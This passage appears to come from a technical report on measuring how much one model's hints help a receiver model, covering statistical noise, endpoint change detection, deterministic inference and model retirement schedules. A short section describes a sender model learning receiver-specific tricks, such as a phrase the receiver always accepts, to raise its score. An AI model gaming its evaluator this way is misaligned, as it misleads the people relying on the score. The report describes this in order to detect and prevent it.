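| Ten runs, paired by task | 16,000 | 2.4 points |

Wang's measurements on real models show improvements of a similar size. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that are about 50% accurate must differ by 11 points to be told apart under the simple formula. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

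This precision applies only to the tasks in the test. To make a claim about tasks of the same kind in general, a laboratory has to include the data noise again and allow for related tasks, such as several questions about one passage, because these do not provide independent evidence. On DROP, a reading comprehension test, Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error.

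Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove prediction noise. Doing so changes the behavior under study, and can turn a task that the receiver solves 60% of the time into one that it always solves. In one of his examples, it triples the variance that averaging cannot remove.

Runs from a single afternoon can also understate the noise, because they may all reach the same servers. When Kaplan tested one unmodified open-weight model on different rented servers, its results varied by up to about 3 points, though the evidence for these small differences was marginal. Spreading the runs over several days includes this variation in the estimate.

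### What chance produces in a large benchmark

Zhang and Long also used their reanalysis of *SkillsBench* to examine how much of the apparent effect of skills could be noise. The 7,554 runs in the reanalysis form 1,421 cells, each containing one agent's runs on one task, with at most three runs per condition.

They randomly reassigned the labels "with skill" and "without skill" among the runs in each cell to find out what chance alone would produce. Shuffling removes any real effect of the skill but keeps the total number of successes. They repeated this 100,000 times for each task and corrected for testing many tasks at once. Of the 83 tasks with usable data, 26 showed a significant gain and none showed a significant loss.

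In 169 cells, the agent did worse with the skill than without it. If skills had no effect, chance would produce about 328 such cells. Many helpful skills and a few harmful ones would also give a total below 328, so the shortfall does not show that every skill is harmless. With so few runs, the test could also have missed real losses. Zhang and Long estimate that, even with 18 agents per task, a test of one task would detect a drop in the pass rate 80% of the time only if the drop were at least about 24 points. Ten runs per condition would reduce this threshold to about 13 points.

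Another check tested whether the losses persisted in runs that had not been used to identify them. In cells with at least two runs per condition, one run from each condition was set aside and the rest were searched for losses. Scores in the cells that showed a loss fell by an average of 56.2 points in the runs used to select them, but by only 9.9 points in the runs set aside (95% interval 2.7 to 16.8). Most of the apparent loss therefore came from selecting unlucky results. Some of it persisted, either because a few skills do harm or because a fault affected several runs in the same condition.

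If a laboratory picks out the tasks whose gains fell most after a suspected update, those tasks will show a large fall even if the receiver has not changed, and the fall will shrink when the laboratory runs them again.

### Two batches that differ for other reasons

The *SkillsBench* runs come from two batches, and the later one has a higher average baseline and a smaller average gain. Results for single tasks changed much more. On a task about clustering clouds on Mars, the average gain was +38 points across seven agents in the first batch and −28 across 13 agents in the second, although the skill files were identical. Of the 13 tasks that had a negative overall gain and appeared in both batches, eight had gains that changed sign from one batch to the other.

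The two batches used different models and different agent software, so although these figures look like drift, they don't show whether any one endpoint (one provider's service for one model) changed over time. The first batch used Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and the second used mostly OpenHands. The first also left out runs that had timed out. The reversal on the Mars task could also be partly chance. Its p-value is 0.029 before correction, and with about 80 tasks, at least one result that extreme is likely to occur by chance.

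### Large gains from undisclosed grading rules

Even a gain far too large to be chance can measure something other than useful help. Zhang and Long found three tasks where the skill disclosed a grading rule that was missing from the task. One of these asked for a spreadsheet with formulas, but the grader read only the formulas' stored results, which some software does not save. Zhang and Long gave the grader two spreadsheets with identical formulas. The one with stored results passed all six tests, and the one without them passed three.

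In another task, the agent had to count flood days, but only the skill defined a flood. The three tasks make up 4% of the cells and 18% of the total gain. Without them, the average gain falls from 18.7 points to 16.1.

Such tasks can make a receiver's update look more important than it is. If a new version saved the results of its formulas by default, its baseline score on the spreadsheet task would rise sharply and the skill's gain would fall sharply. That fall would be real and repeatable, but it would come from one change in the receiver's default behavior and show little about how well the receiver uses instructions.

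### A rule that worked on shuffled data

Zhang and Long tested a rule that loads a skill only when the agent's unaided pass rate is below 80%, since strong agents may not need skills. On the recorded runs, the rule scored 2.9 points higher than always loading the skill. When they shuffled the labels so that skills could have no effect, the rule's advantage rose to 4.5 points. On runs not used to decide whether to load the skill, the advantage was 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 0.9.

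The apparent advantage comes from using the same runs both to decide whether to include the skill and to score that decision. Suppose an agent passes a task 70% of the time with or without the skill. It will pass all three unaided runs 34% of the time. The rule then leaves out the skill and is scored at a 100% pass rate, when the true rate is 70%. Averaged over all outcomes, chance alone adds about 10 percentage points to the rule's measured pass rate.

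The same kind of error can affect a comparison between dates. If the baseline is 3 points too high by chance, the gain will be 3 points too low. An improved receiver often produces the same pattern of a higher baseline and a smaller gain. Using one set of unaided runs to check the baseline and another to calculate the gain avoids this error.

### Testing the endpoint directly

Rerunning hundreds of tasks every week is expensive. It is cheaper to check whether the endpoint's output has changed at all, using requests unrelated to the tasks. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly sends the letter "x" and asks for one token (a word or word fragment) in reply. Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave them.

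Log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, partly because servers process different users' requests together. The method averages each token's log probability over many requests and compares the averages from two periods. To test whether the difference is larger than expected by chance, it repeatedly shuffles the requests between the periods, much as Zhang and Long shuffled their labels.

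Chauvin and colleagues compared the method with two alternatives on 290 altered copies of five open-weight models. They made the copies by training the models further, adding random noise to the weights, or deleting some of the weights. AUROC here measures how well each test separates the altered copies from unaltered ones.

| Test | What it compares | AUROC | Cost of hourly testing for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
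| Log probability tracking | Probabilities of one token after "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Wording of replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The algebra test is close to what a laboratory does when it reruns its baseline. Its AUROC is not clearly lower than that of log probability tracking, since their 95% intervals overlap, but the test costs over 2,000 times as much at GPT-4.1's prices. Log probability tracking is better at detecting very small changes and could detect a single step of further training.

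The team then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years of observation, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint has about a 35% chance of changing at least once in six months. The rate varied widely by provider, from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to none at OpenAI in 6.9 endpoint-years. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models that other companies hosted.

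No provider confirmed any of the changes. Nebius said it makes changes regularly but would not discuss particular ones. Chauvin and colleagues set a high detection threshold to avoid false alarms, so they probably missed smaller changes. Even if they had missed none, finding no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. Ristea and Mavroudis later counted 129 backend identifiers in two months for the snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, one of the OpenAI endpoints where Chauvin and colleagues had detected no change. The studies cover different periods, but together they suggest that many configuration changes have little effect on the output.

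The method works only if the API returns log probabilities, which 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter did. The provider must also allow very short replies, and in September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative, B3IT, that needs only the text of the reply. It searches for short prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely to come first at temperature zero. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so one of the two tokens stops appearing. On altered copies of nine open-weight models, B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.90 at $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method reached 0.88 at $67 a year.

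Chauvin and colleagues used B3IT to test 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the changelog of the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. B3IT fails when the provider hides the model's reasoning, because the first token is then invisible.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares 800 short replies at a time and combines the evidence over successive tests. A provider confirmed that one of the alarms coincided with a hardware switch. Combining evidence matters for any regular check, because a laboratory that runs a separate test every week at the 95% level should expect two or three false alarms a year.

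### A control with no change

Kaplan's study of changes in models' dispositions includes a control that a usefulness study could copy. He put every question to each version of a model twice and compared the two sets of answers. Nothing had changed between the two runs, so any difference was noise. On questions about seeking extra resources or access, he had 40 such pairs of runs, and the two runs in a pair typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 pairs, the number expected by chance.

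With 30 questions, each in six wordings, Kaplan's test could detect a change of about 3 points 80% of the time for a model that nearly always gave the same kind of answer. For models whose answers varied more, the smallest change it could detect that often was 6.5 to 11 points. Most of the noise came from the tested models and only 2% to 16% from the model that classified their answers, so more questions would have improved the test more than a better classifier. Kaplan did not test any provider's updates.

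For a usefulness score, the equivalent control is to score the same hints twice on the same receiver within a few days. The two gains should be nearly equal, and repeating this several times shows how much the gain can differ between two dates by chance. This estimate also includes noise from the grader and the agent software, which the standard error formula leaves out.

### Whether a detected change matters

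The endpoint tests detect changes that may have no practical effect on a gain. A single training step barely alters a model, and a hardware switch may leave its accuracy the same. In one case from the log probability study, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, and Chauvin and colleagues think the cause was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer. An alarm is a reason to measure the gain again, but it is not evidence that the gain has changed.

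A test can also detect no change when the gain has changed. Sending the letter "x" will not trigger a new safety classifier that blocks some of the hints, or reveal that the provider now sends long or difficult requests to another model. A change that only makes replies shorter could leave the first token the same but cut off the working that the receiver needs to use a hint.

Checking whether the gain is stable requires measuring the gain itself, and a non-significant difference between dates is not enough to show stability. For each null result, Kaplan uses a 90% interval to report how large a change is still consistent with the data. Suppose the gain from the 400 tasks differs by 1 point between two dates. With ten paired runs, the interval is about −1 to 3 points, which rules out a change of 5 points. With one paired run, it is about −5 to 7 points, so a 5-point change remains possible.

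### A decision procedure

A laboratory can prepare for a suspected change by storing the hints, prompts, settings, grading program and every raw response from the first date. On that date, it should also run the no-change control and decide how large a change in the gain would matter. When a later score looks different, it can take the following steps.

1. Grade the stored responses again with the current grading program. If the old score changes, the grading is at least part of the cause.
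2. Repeat the baseline on the same tasks, with several runs spread over several days. Count refusals and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.
3. Score the stored hints again, alternating aided and unaided requests, and calculate the gain, the repair rate and the harm rate. This step is necessary even if the baseline has not moved, because the gain can fall sharply while the baseline changes little, as in Chen and colleagues' comparison of two GPT-4 versions.
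4. Look for a cause only if the baseline or the gain has moved by more than the noise allows.

Rescoring the stored hints separates a change in the receiver from a change in the sender. Suppose the laboratory has also updated its sender, and the new hints score 4 points in September. If the March hints still score about 10, the new hints are probably worse. If the March hints now score about 4 as well, the new hints are probably about as good as the old ones, and the receiver or the software around it has changed.

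| Baseline | Gain from the stored hints | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No sign of a relevant change in the receiver |
| Higher | Lower | The receiver needs less help, or uses it differently |
| Unchanged | Lower | The receiver follows the hints less well, or refuses some of them |
| Lower | Higher | The receiver may have a new answer format or refuse tasks that lack a hint |

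When the baseline has risen, the formula for the gain shows how much of the fall in gain the higher baseline could explain. In the example with 400 tasks, the hints repair 55% of the receiver's failures and spoil 20% of its successes. If those rates stayed the same and the baseline rose from 60% to 70%, the gain would drop from 10 points to 2.5. A measured gain well below 2.5 would suggest that the receiver also uses the hints less well. The calculation is only a guide, because some of the repairs and harms counted in single runs happen by chance.

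A same-day comparison between the current model and an older snapshot gives the best evidence about the cause. If no older snapshot is still available, the laboratory can check whether the change coincides with a changelog entry, an alarm from an endpoint test or an update to its own agent software. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) warns that evidence about a model's family does not establish its exact version, and that neither the family nor the version establishes how the provider routes each request. If the cause remains unknown, the laboratory can still report both gains with their dates, baselines and standard errors.

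## Open-weight models as fixed receivers

A laboratory can avoid unexplained changes in a hosted receiver by using a fixed receiver, which is an open-weight model that the laboratory stores with its running conditions and reuses unchanged. It stores the running conditions because several files and settings besides the weights affect what the model writes.

### What to store

| Stored item | What can change without it |
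|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | A later download under the same name may contain different files |
| Tokenizer | The same hint reaches the model cut into different units |
| Chat template | The model may not recognise where the task ends and its answer begins |
| System prompt | Baseline, answer format and trust in hints can all move |
| Sampling settings | Answers become more or less random, or stop at a different length |
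| Numerical precision | Close choices between words can go the other way |
| Inference software and its version | Default settings, the order of calculations and the reading of answers can differ |
| Type and number of GPUs | The order of calculations can differ |

A hash is safer than a name because it changes if the files do. Ristea and Mavroudis give the example of Git, a system for tracking versions of files. A developer can move a Git tag, the label that usually marks a release, to other files, but cannot move a hash. However, a hash does not preserve the files. In 2016, thousands of programs broke when one small package, left-pad, was removed from a public registry. The laboratory therefore needs its own copy of the files as well as the hash.

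The chat template, which is easy to overlook, arranges the system prompt, the task and earlier messages into the format the model learned in training. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a developer ran Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, with vLLM, a widely used program for running models. The test counted valid tool calls, which are structured requests to use a program such as a search engine. Moonshot's own API produced 1,286, and the first attempt with vLLM produced 218.

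The main cause was that vLLM did not pass a setting to the template. Without that setting, the template left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model often continued the conversation as plain text. The template also inserted a fragment of code where an earlier message was empty. Moonshot corrected the template in its published files without changing the model's name. If one laboratory downloaded Kimi K2 before the correction and another downloaded it afterward, they could therefore have identical weights but very different receivers.

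Wrong sampling settings are another common fault. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, such settings caused a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users reported for a later model, K2 Thinking. Moonshot's API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 in thinking mode, so a laboratory that set the temperature to zero for reproducibility would be running the model outside its intended conditions.

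### Why identical weights can give different text

At temperature zero, a model always picks the most probable next token, so identical weights should give identical text. In practice they often do not, because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

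On a server, the order of additions depends on the batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case. With one request, the software may split a sum between two processors and combine the parts, as (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, it can keep both processors busy by giving each one whole sums, so it adds a, b, c and d in turn. Other people's requests can therefore change the last digits of a result.

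The change usually has no visible effect, but it can alter the output when two tokens are almost equally likely. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) describe one run that gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run of the same model on the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two runs chose different words.

Once two replies differ by a token, they drift apart, because each token depends on all the tokens before it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then repeated them under a normal server load. The two versions of a reply often matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but in most replies the second difference followed almost immediately.

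In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. According to the lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the model wrote 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

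Hardware and batch size can affect a model's accuracy as well as its wording, though different wording doesn't always mean a different answer. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems had a standard deviation across the set-ups of 9.15 percentage points in the common 16-bit format BF16 and zero in the more precise 32-bit format FP32.

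The standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME 2024 is close to a worst case. The test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the model reasons at great length, so small differences can change a token at many points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points. Still, the AIME result is a good reason to measure baseline and aided accuracy on the same set-up. If a laboratory ran each once, on different set-ups, the measured gain from a useless hint would have a standard deviation of about 13 points (9.15 × √2).

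### Exact repetition and its cost

Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by rewriting the kernels, the programs that carry out calculations on a GPU, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts about Feynman were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26.

The research group LMSYS built on these kernels for SGLang, another program for running models. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% in deterministic mode. Every test gave a single output in that mode, while 50 trials of one test in normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs.

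Later measurements showed larger slowdowns. When Gond and colleagues added one request that needed exact repetition to ten that did not, SGLang switched the whole batch to the slower kernels. Total output was about 415 tokens per second, compared with 931 when all 11 requests ran normally. Zhao and colleagues report a loss of up to 74% on much larger models.

Both teams propose faster methods. Gond and colleagues generate text at full speed, then recheck it in blocks of fixed size and redo any tokens that differ. Zhao and colleagues fill each batch with dummy requests to keep its size constant, and report 15% to 324% more output than with the rewritten kernels.

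A receiver's output still depends on its hardware. Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical results only when the weights, hardware, software and division of the model between GPUs stay the same. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) introduces kernels that also give identical results when the number of GPUs changes, but a new type of GPU or a new software version can still alter the text.

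A usefulness score does not need to be exactly repeatable. A deterministic run gives the same score every time, but that score is still one draw from many possible ones, because a trivial change to the wording of a hint could have changed the receiver's answer. Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging over several runs at a temperature above zero, or using FP32 if only a single run at temperature zero is possible.

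Exact repetition is more useful for checking that the receiver has not changed. A laboratory can store the replies to 20 prompts and rerun the prompts in deterministic mode before each round of scoring. If every reply matches, an accidental change to the weights, template or settings is very unlikely. With a hosted model, the laboratory would need a statistical test such as log probability tracking, and would learn less from it.

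### Renting the same weights from a host

Many experimenters pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model instead of downloading it themselves. The host controls the precision, the software and the hardware, and often the template, so the receiver is fixed only if the host keeps all of these unchanged.

Abraham and Bucknall examined seven hosts as well as the nine model developers. Of the hosts, only Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it serves each model. It states that it serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in MXFP4, a format that uses about four bits per number. Groq serves the same weights at a precision it does not disclose. A study that names only "gpt-oss-120b" could therefore have used either host's version, and readers cannot find out whether Groq's precision has changed since.

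A host can also replace the model. Groq automatically sends requests for some older Llama names to newer versions, according to its documentation. Sarkar found that hosts also withdraw open models. Hosts accounted for most of the endpoint changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected. Even a host that discloses its precision may not let users publish a comparison, since Together AI's terms prohibit "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

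Replicate comes closest to offering a fixed receiver for rent. It identifies each model version by a content hash and keeps older versions available through its API, so an experimenter who records the hash can request the same files later. The experimenter still depends on Replicate to stay in business, keep the version online and run the files that the hash identifies.

Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* reports that the company's Kimi K2 model performs inconsistently across API vendors. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* documentation, Moonshot's test sends a vendor a standard set of conversations and compares the vendor's tool calls with stored results from Moonshot's API. When Moonshot later extended the checks to other tasks, it described the difference between other companies' APIs and its own as "widespread". However, it gave scores only for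 its own API, and it competes with these vendors for customers.

The developer's experience with vLLM supports Moonshot's account and shows that Moonshot's API includes more than the model's weights. After the template corrections, vLLM produced 1,007 valid tool calls according to the article's table, or 971 according to its text. The table also lists 318 invalid calls, often because the model called a tool missing from the request. Moonshot's API produced no invalid calls because it restricts the model to the tools in the request. It also rewrites the labels of earlier tool calls into the expected format.

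A laboratory that runs Kimi K2 itself has a different receiver from Moonshot's customers. Its scores can still be compared over time if its version stays the same, but it should not present them as results for the Kimi API. Renting a server and installing the stored software on it is a reasonable compromise, since only the hardware is outside the laboratory's control.

### How far open models are behind

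A reasonable objection to fixed receivers is that people use hints with current commercial models, not with the model a laboratory downloaded. How much this matters depends partly on how different open and closed models are.

The research organisation Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In May 2026 it reported that since January the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points.

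The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 finding that open models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the best open model. In September, Epoch estimated a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

So the best open model is a fairly good substitute for a current commercial model when a laboratory chooses it. However, these figures describe the largest open models, and most usefulness studies use much smaller ones. Models of equal ability can also respond differently to hints. In the skill studies described earlier, receivers with similar baselines often had very different gains.

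A small receiver is the right choice for some questions. Roytburg and colleagues wanted to know whether weaker models can follow a stronger model's reasoning, because developers may use weak models to supervise strong ones or train small models on strong models' traces. Phi-3-Mini suits that purpose better than the latest commercial model.

### Senders that learn one receiver's quirks

A sender trained on one fixed receiver can improve its score by learning tricks that work only on that receiver. For example, the receiver might accept any hint that begins with a certain phrase, or give more weight to the last sentence of a hint than to the rest. Such tricks keep working throughout training because the receiver never changes. The same can happen without training if a researcher tries many instructions for the sender and keeps the one with the highest score.

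The usual remedy is to train on several receivers and hold one back for the final test. Suppose that before training, the sender's hints raise scores by 10 points on each of two training receivers and by 9 on the held-out receiver. After training, they raise scores by 18 points on the first two. If the gain on the held-out receiver has risen to 15, most of the improvement is general. If it is still 9, the sender has probably learned quirks that the two training receivers share.

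A held-out receiver is useful only while it has no influence on the sender. If the laboratory saves ten copies of the sender during training and keeps the one that scores best on the held-out receiver, that score is no longer an independent test. The held-out receiver should also come from a different model family, and the developer's name is not always a reliable guide to the family. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for example, is a DeepSeek model built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models and may share its quirks.

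A good result on the held-out receiver is evidence only about models somewhat like it. Different receivers can rank the same senders differently, especially when the senders' scores are close, so a laboratory with several fixed receivers should publish the score from each receiver as well as the average.

### The cost of a strong receiver and the limits of a weak one

The best open models need expensive hardware. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, according to *Born To Be Agentic*. At eight bits each, the weights alone take up about a terabyte, roughly the combined memory of eight 140-gigabyte GPUs. Phi-3-Mini has 3.8 billion parameters, which take up less than 8 gigabytes at 16 bits each and fit on a single ordinary GPU.

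A laboratory can score hints routinely on small receivers and rent hardware for a large one a few times a year. Moonshot's full set of vendor checks took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, which gives a rough idea of the compute a thorough measurement needs.

A small receiver may be too weak to use expert help. If a hint names the right theorem but the receiver cannot apply it, the hint scores zero, the same as a useless hint. In two of the skill studies, the weakest models gained the least.

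In Roytburg and colleagues' study, GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 senders, solving 81% of the problems, but its traces ranked eleventh for helping the two small receivers. Across all the senders, accuracy and usefulness had a weak negative correlation (−0.39). They suggest that concise traces leave out steps that a weaker receiver needs.

But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which solved 70% of the problems, ranked first and third, so a strong sender can write traces that weak receivers follow. The order of the senders also held up on much stronger receivers, as an earlier section described. The low ranking of GPT-OSS-120B is therefore probably due more to its traces than to the weakness of the two receivers. However, the senders could solve these problems, so the result may not extend to the hardest expert tasks.

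A laboratory can test whether a receiver is too weak for scoring hints on a task by giving it a complete, correct solution with only the final answer removed. If the receiver still fails, the laboratory should drop the task or use a stronger receiver.

### What age does to the score

A fixed receiver falls further behind the best closed models every year. If a laboratory chooses a model that is four months behind and keeps it for three years, the receiver will be 40 months behind, but its baseline on the same tasks will not have changed.

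Suppose a fixed receiver solves 40% of a set of tasks without hints in 2026 and a commercial model solves 60%. By 2029 the commercial model's successor solves 95%, so hints can raise its score by at most 5 points, and differences between senders are hard to tell from chance. The fixed receiver still solves 40%, so if sender A's hints raise its score by 30 points and sender B's by 22, the laboratory can detect the difference.

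That difference has become less relevant because many of the hints explain things that current models work out for themselves. A sender that is very good at explaining basic steps could score highest with the old receiver and not help users of a 2029 model at all. The old score still validly measures how well each sender helps a 2026 model, and is misleading only if readers take it as a measure of help to current models.

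The old receiver will also become less useful for comparing senders as they improve. Aided accuracy approaches 100%, so two excellent senders might gain 58 and 59 of the possible 60 points. Harder tasks would separate them, but the old receiver may be too weak to use help with those tasks. Later senders may also write traces longer than the receiver can accept.

One advantage of an old receiver is that its training data cannot include tasks written after its training ended, so its baseline on those tasks does not include memorised answers. A laboratory that updates its receiver every year has to check each new one for memorisation.

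Old weights also need software and hardware that still work. A new GPU may not run the stored version of the inference software, and updating that software can change the text the model generates even if the weights are identical. It is safest to move a fixed receiver to new hardware while the old machine still works, because the laboratory can then score the same hints on both machines and measure any change in the gain.

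## Current production models as receivers

Suppose a company runs a customer-support assistant on a commercial model and is considering adding a second model to write a short plan for each request before the assistant answers. The company needs to know whether the plans help its current assistant. Testing the plans on a stored open-weight receiver gives a more repeatable score, but that score measures how much they help a different model.

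### The argument from relevance

Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 requests a month and each plan costs 2 cents, for a total of $200 a month. On an open-weight receiver, the plans raise the share of requests resolved by 15 points, so the company would expect 1,500 more resolved requests at about 13 cents each. If the gain on the production model is only 2 points, the company gets 200 more at $1 each. If the gain is zero, the $200 buys no additional resolved requests.

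Help that the production model no longer needs should score near zero. If the model always checks the order date, a plan that reminds it to do so adds nothing, however clear the plan is, and a score of zero is correct. Dividing the gain by the headroom, which is the share of requests the assistant fails to resolve without the plans, would obscure how little the plans help. If the assistant already resolves 95% of requests and the plans add 1 point, the normalized gain is 20%, but the company resolves only one more request in every hundred.

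Some usefulness scores of zero have causes the company could fix, such as a safety filter that blocks the plans or a model that does not use them. An average near zero can also include a few kinds of request where the plans help a lot. In Brett's telecommunications study, the strongest model gained little overall but still needed the skill for rules it could not find elsewhere. A company with similar results could pay for plans only for the requests where they help.

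Small gains take many tasks to measure. Suppose the plans make 2% of requests succeed that would have failed, and 1% fail that would have succeeded. By the paired formula from the section on random variation, it takes at least about 1,150 tasks to distinguish this 1-point gain from zero. The assistant handles that many requests in four days, but someone still has to judge whether it resolved each one.

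The receiver in this decision is the whole application, including its system prompt, tools and safety filters. An assistant prompted to distrust instructions in supplied text may also distrust the plans, and a search tool may already find what the plans contain. The company should therefore send its test requests through its own application rather than straight to the model.

Production applications sometimes run on older models. In September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, partly to keep capacity for existing applications. For a company still running one of those applications, the older model is the relevant receiver.

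### How long a pinned version lasts

Pinning a snapshot keeps a production receiver fixed only until the provider retires that snapshot. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models (*Model deprecations*). OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialized variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. It may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. The June 2026 version of Google's *Gemini deprecations* lists the earliest possible shutdown dates and promises advance notice, but doesn't specify how much.

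The table shows how these policies have worked in practice, as of early December 2026. Lifetimes run from the release date or the date in the model's name.

| Model | End date | Lifetime | Notice | Result of a later request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | April 20, 2026 | 25 months | 60 days | Fails |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2026 | 12 months | 61 days | Fails |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months | 61 days | Fails |
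| GPT-5 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months | 6 months | Fails |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | January 14, 2027 | 29 months | 3 months | Fails |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | December 1, 2026 | 17 months | 29 days | Goes to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | October 8, 2026 | 8 weeks | Same day | Goes to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 15, 2026 | 9 weeks | 14 days | Goes to Gemini 4 Carbon |

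Six of the models Anthropic released in 2025 now have retirement dates, each 12 to 15 months after release. If a team runs its experiments six months after such a model's release and takes eight months to publish, the receiver may be retired in the month the paper comes out. Choosing a newer model usually leaves more time. Anthropic gives a tentative earliest retirement date for each active model, such as September 22, 2027, for Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's API has an optional field for a model's shutdown date, which a script can check before each round of scoring.

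On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. That is three months' notice, half the minimum for generally available models. Its deprecations page gives no reason. The announcement also covers GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, the two receivers that Asawa and colleagues used to train their advisors for translation and taxes. After the shutdown, other researchers will not be able to repeat that training or check the resulting gains on those two tasks through OpenAI's standard API.

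OpenAI retires fine-tuned versions of a model on the same date as the model itself, so a laboratory cannot keep a hosted receiver available for longer by fine-tuning it.

### Redirected requests

Anthropic and OpenAI reject requests for a retired model, so the experimenter learns that it is gone. Google has started to send such requests to another model instead. According to its release notes, requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` have gone to `gemini-3.8-flash` since October 8, 2026, and requests for `gemini-3.5-flash` have gone to `gemini-3.6-flash`. The old names now work as aliases, although they look like fixed versions.

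A laboratory that scores its hints with an automatic weekly script could therefore change receivers without noticing. Google published the change, so it does not count as a silent update, but the script might keep running anyway. An error message is less convenient for customers but better for reproducibility, because it forces the laboratory to choose a new receiver and record the choice.

The replacement is not always the closest equivalent. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, reports that since December 1 requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to a Flash model and requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash have gone to a Flash-Lite model. Because the replacements are newer, a laboratory cannot predict from the names alone whether its baseline will rise or fall.

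A redirect from Gemini 4 Argon to its replacement, Gemini 4 Carbon, could change a gain because of a study's limit on output length. Google warns that Carbon may spend more tokens thinking about complex tasks, and advises developers to review their output limits. If a study keeps its old limit, some answers may be cut off before the receiver states a result, and the grader will mark them wrong. Hints that shorten the thinking would then raise accuracy by letting more answers finish, so their score could increase even though Carbon needs no help with the problems themselves.

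Published shutdown schedules also change. In June 2026, Google listed October 16 as the earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On September 18, Google wrote that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice. According to Releasebot, Google deprecated 2.5 Pro on November 2 and began redirecting requests on December 1, which gave teams that had relied on the September statement 29 days to finish their experiments.

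### One model on two platforms

A model can remain available on another platform after its developer retires it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* lists August 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the same model.

The extra months were open only to existing Google Cloud customers. An outside team that read a paper in May would have been too late to check it unless the team already used the model on Google Cloud. AWS has had a similar rule for Bedrock, its service that offers models from several developers. New customers cannot use a model in its final phase, and existing customers who have not used it for a long time may lose access. The model's provider may also raise the price during the last months.

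AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a different policy for models launched since September 7, 2026, and directs customers to each model's card for its end-of-life terms. A laboratory therefore has to check the terms for its receiver on the platform it uses.

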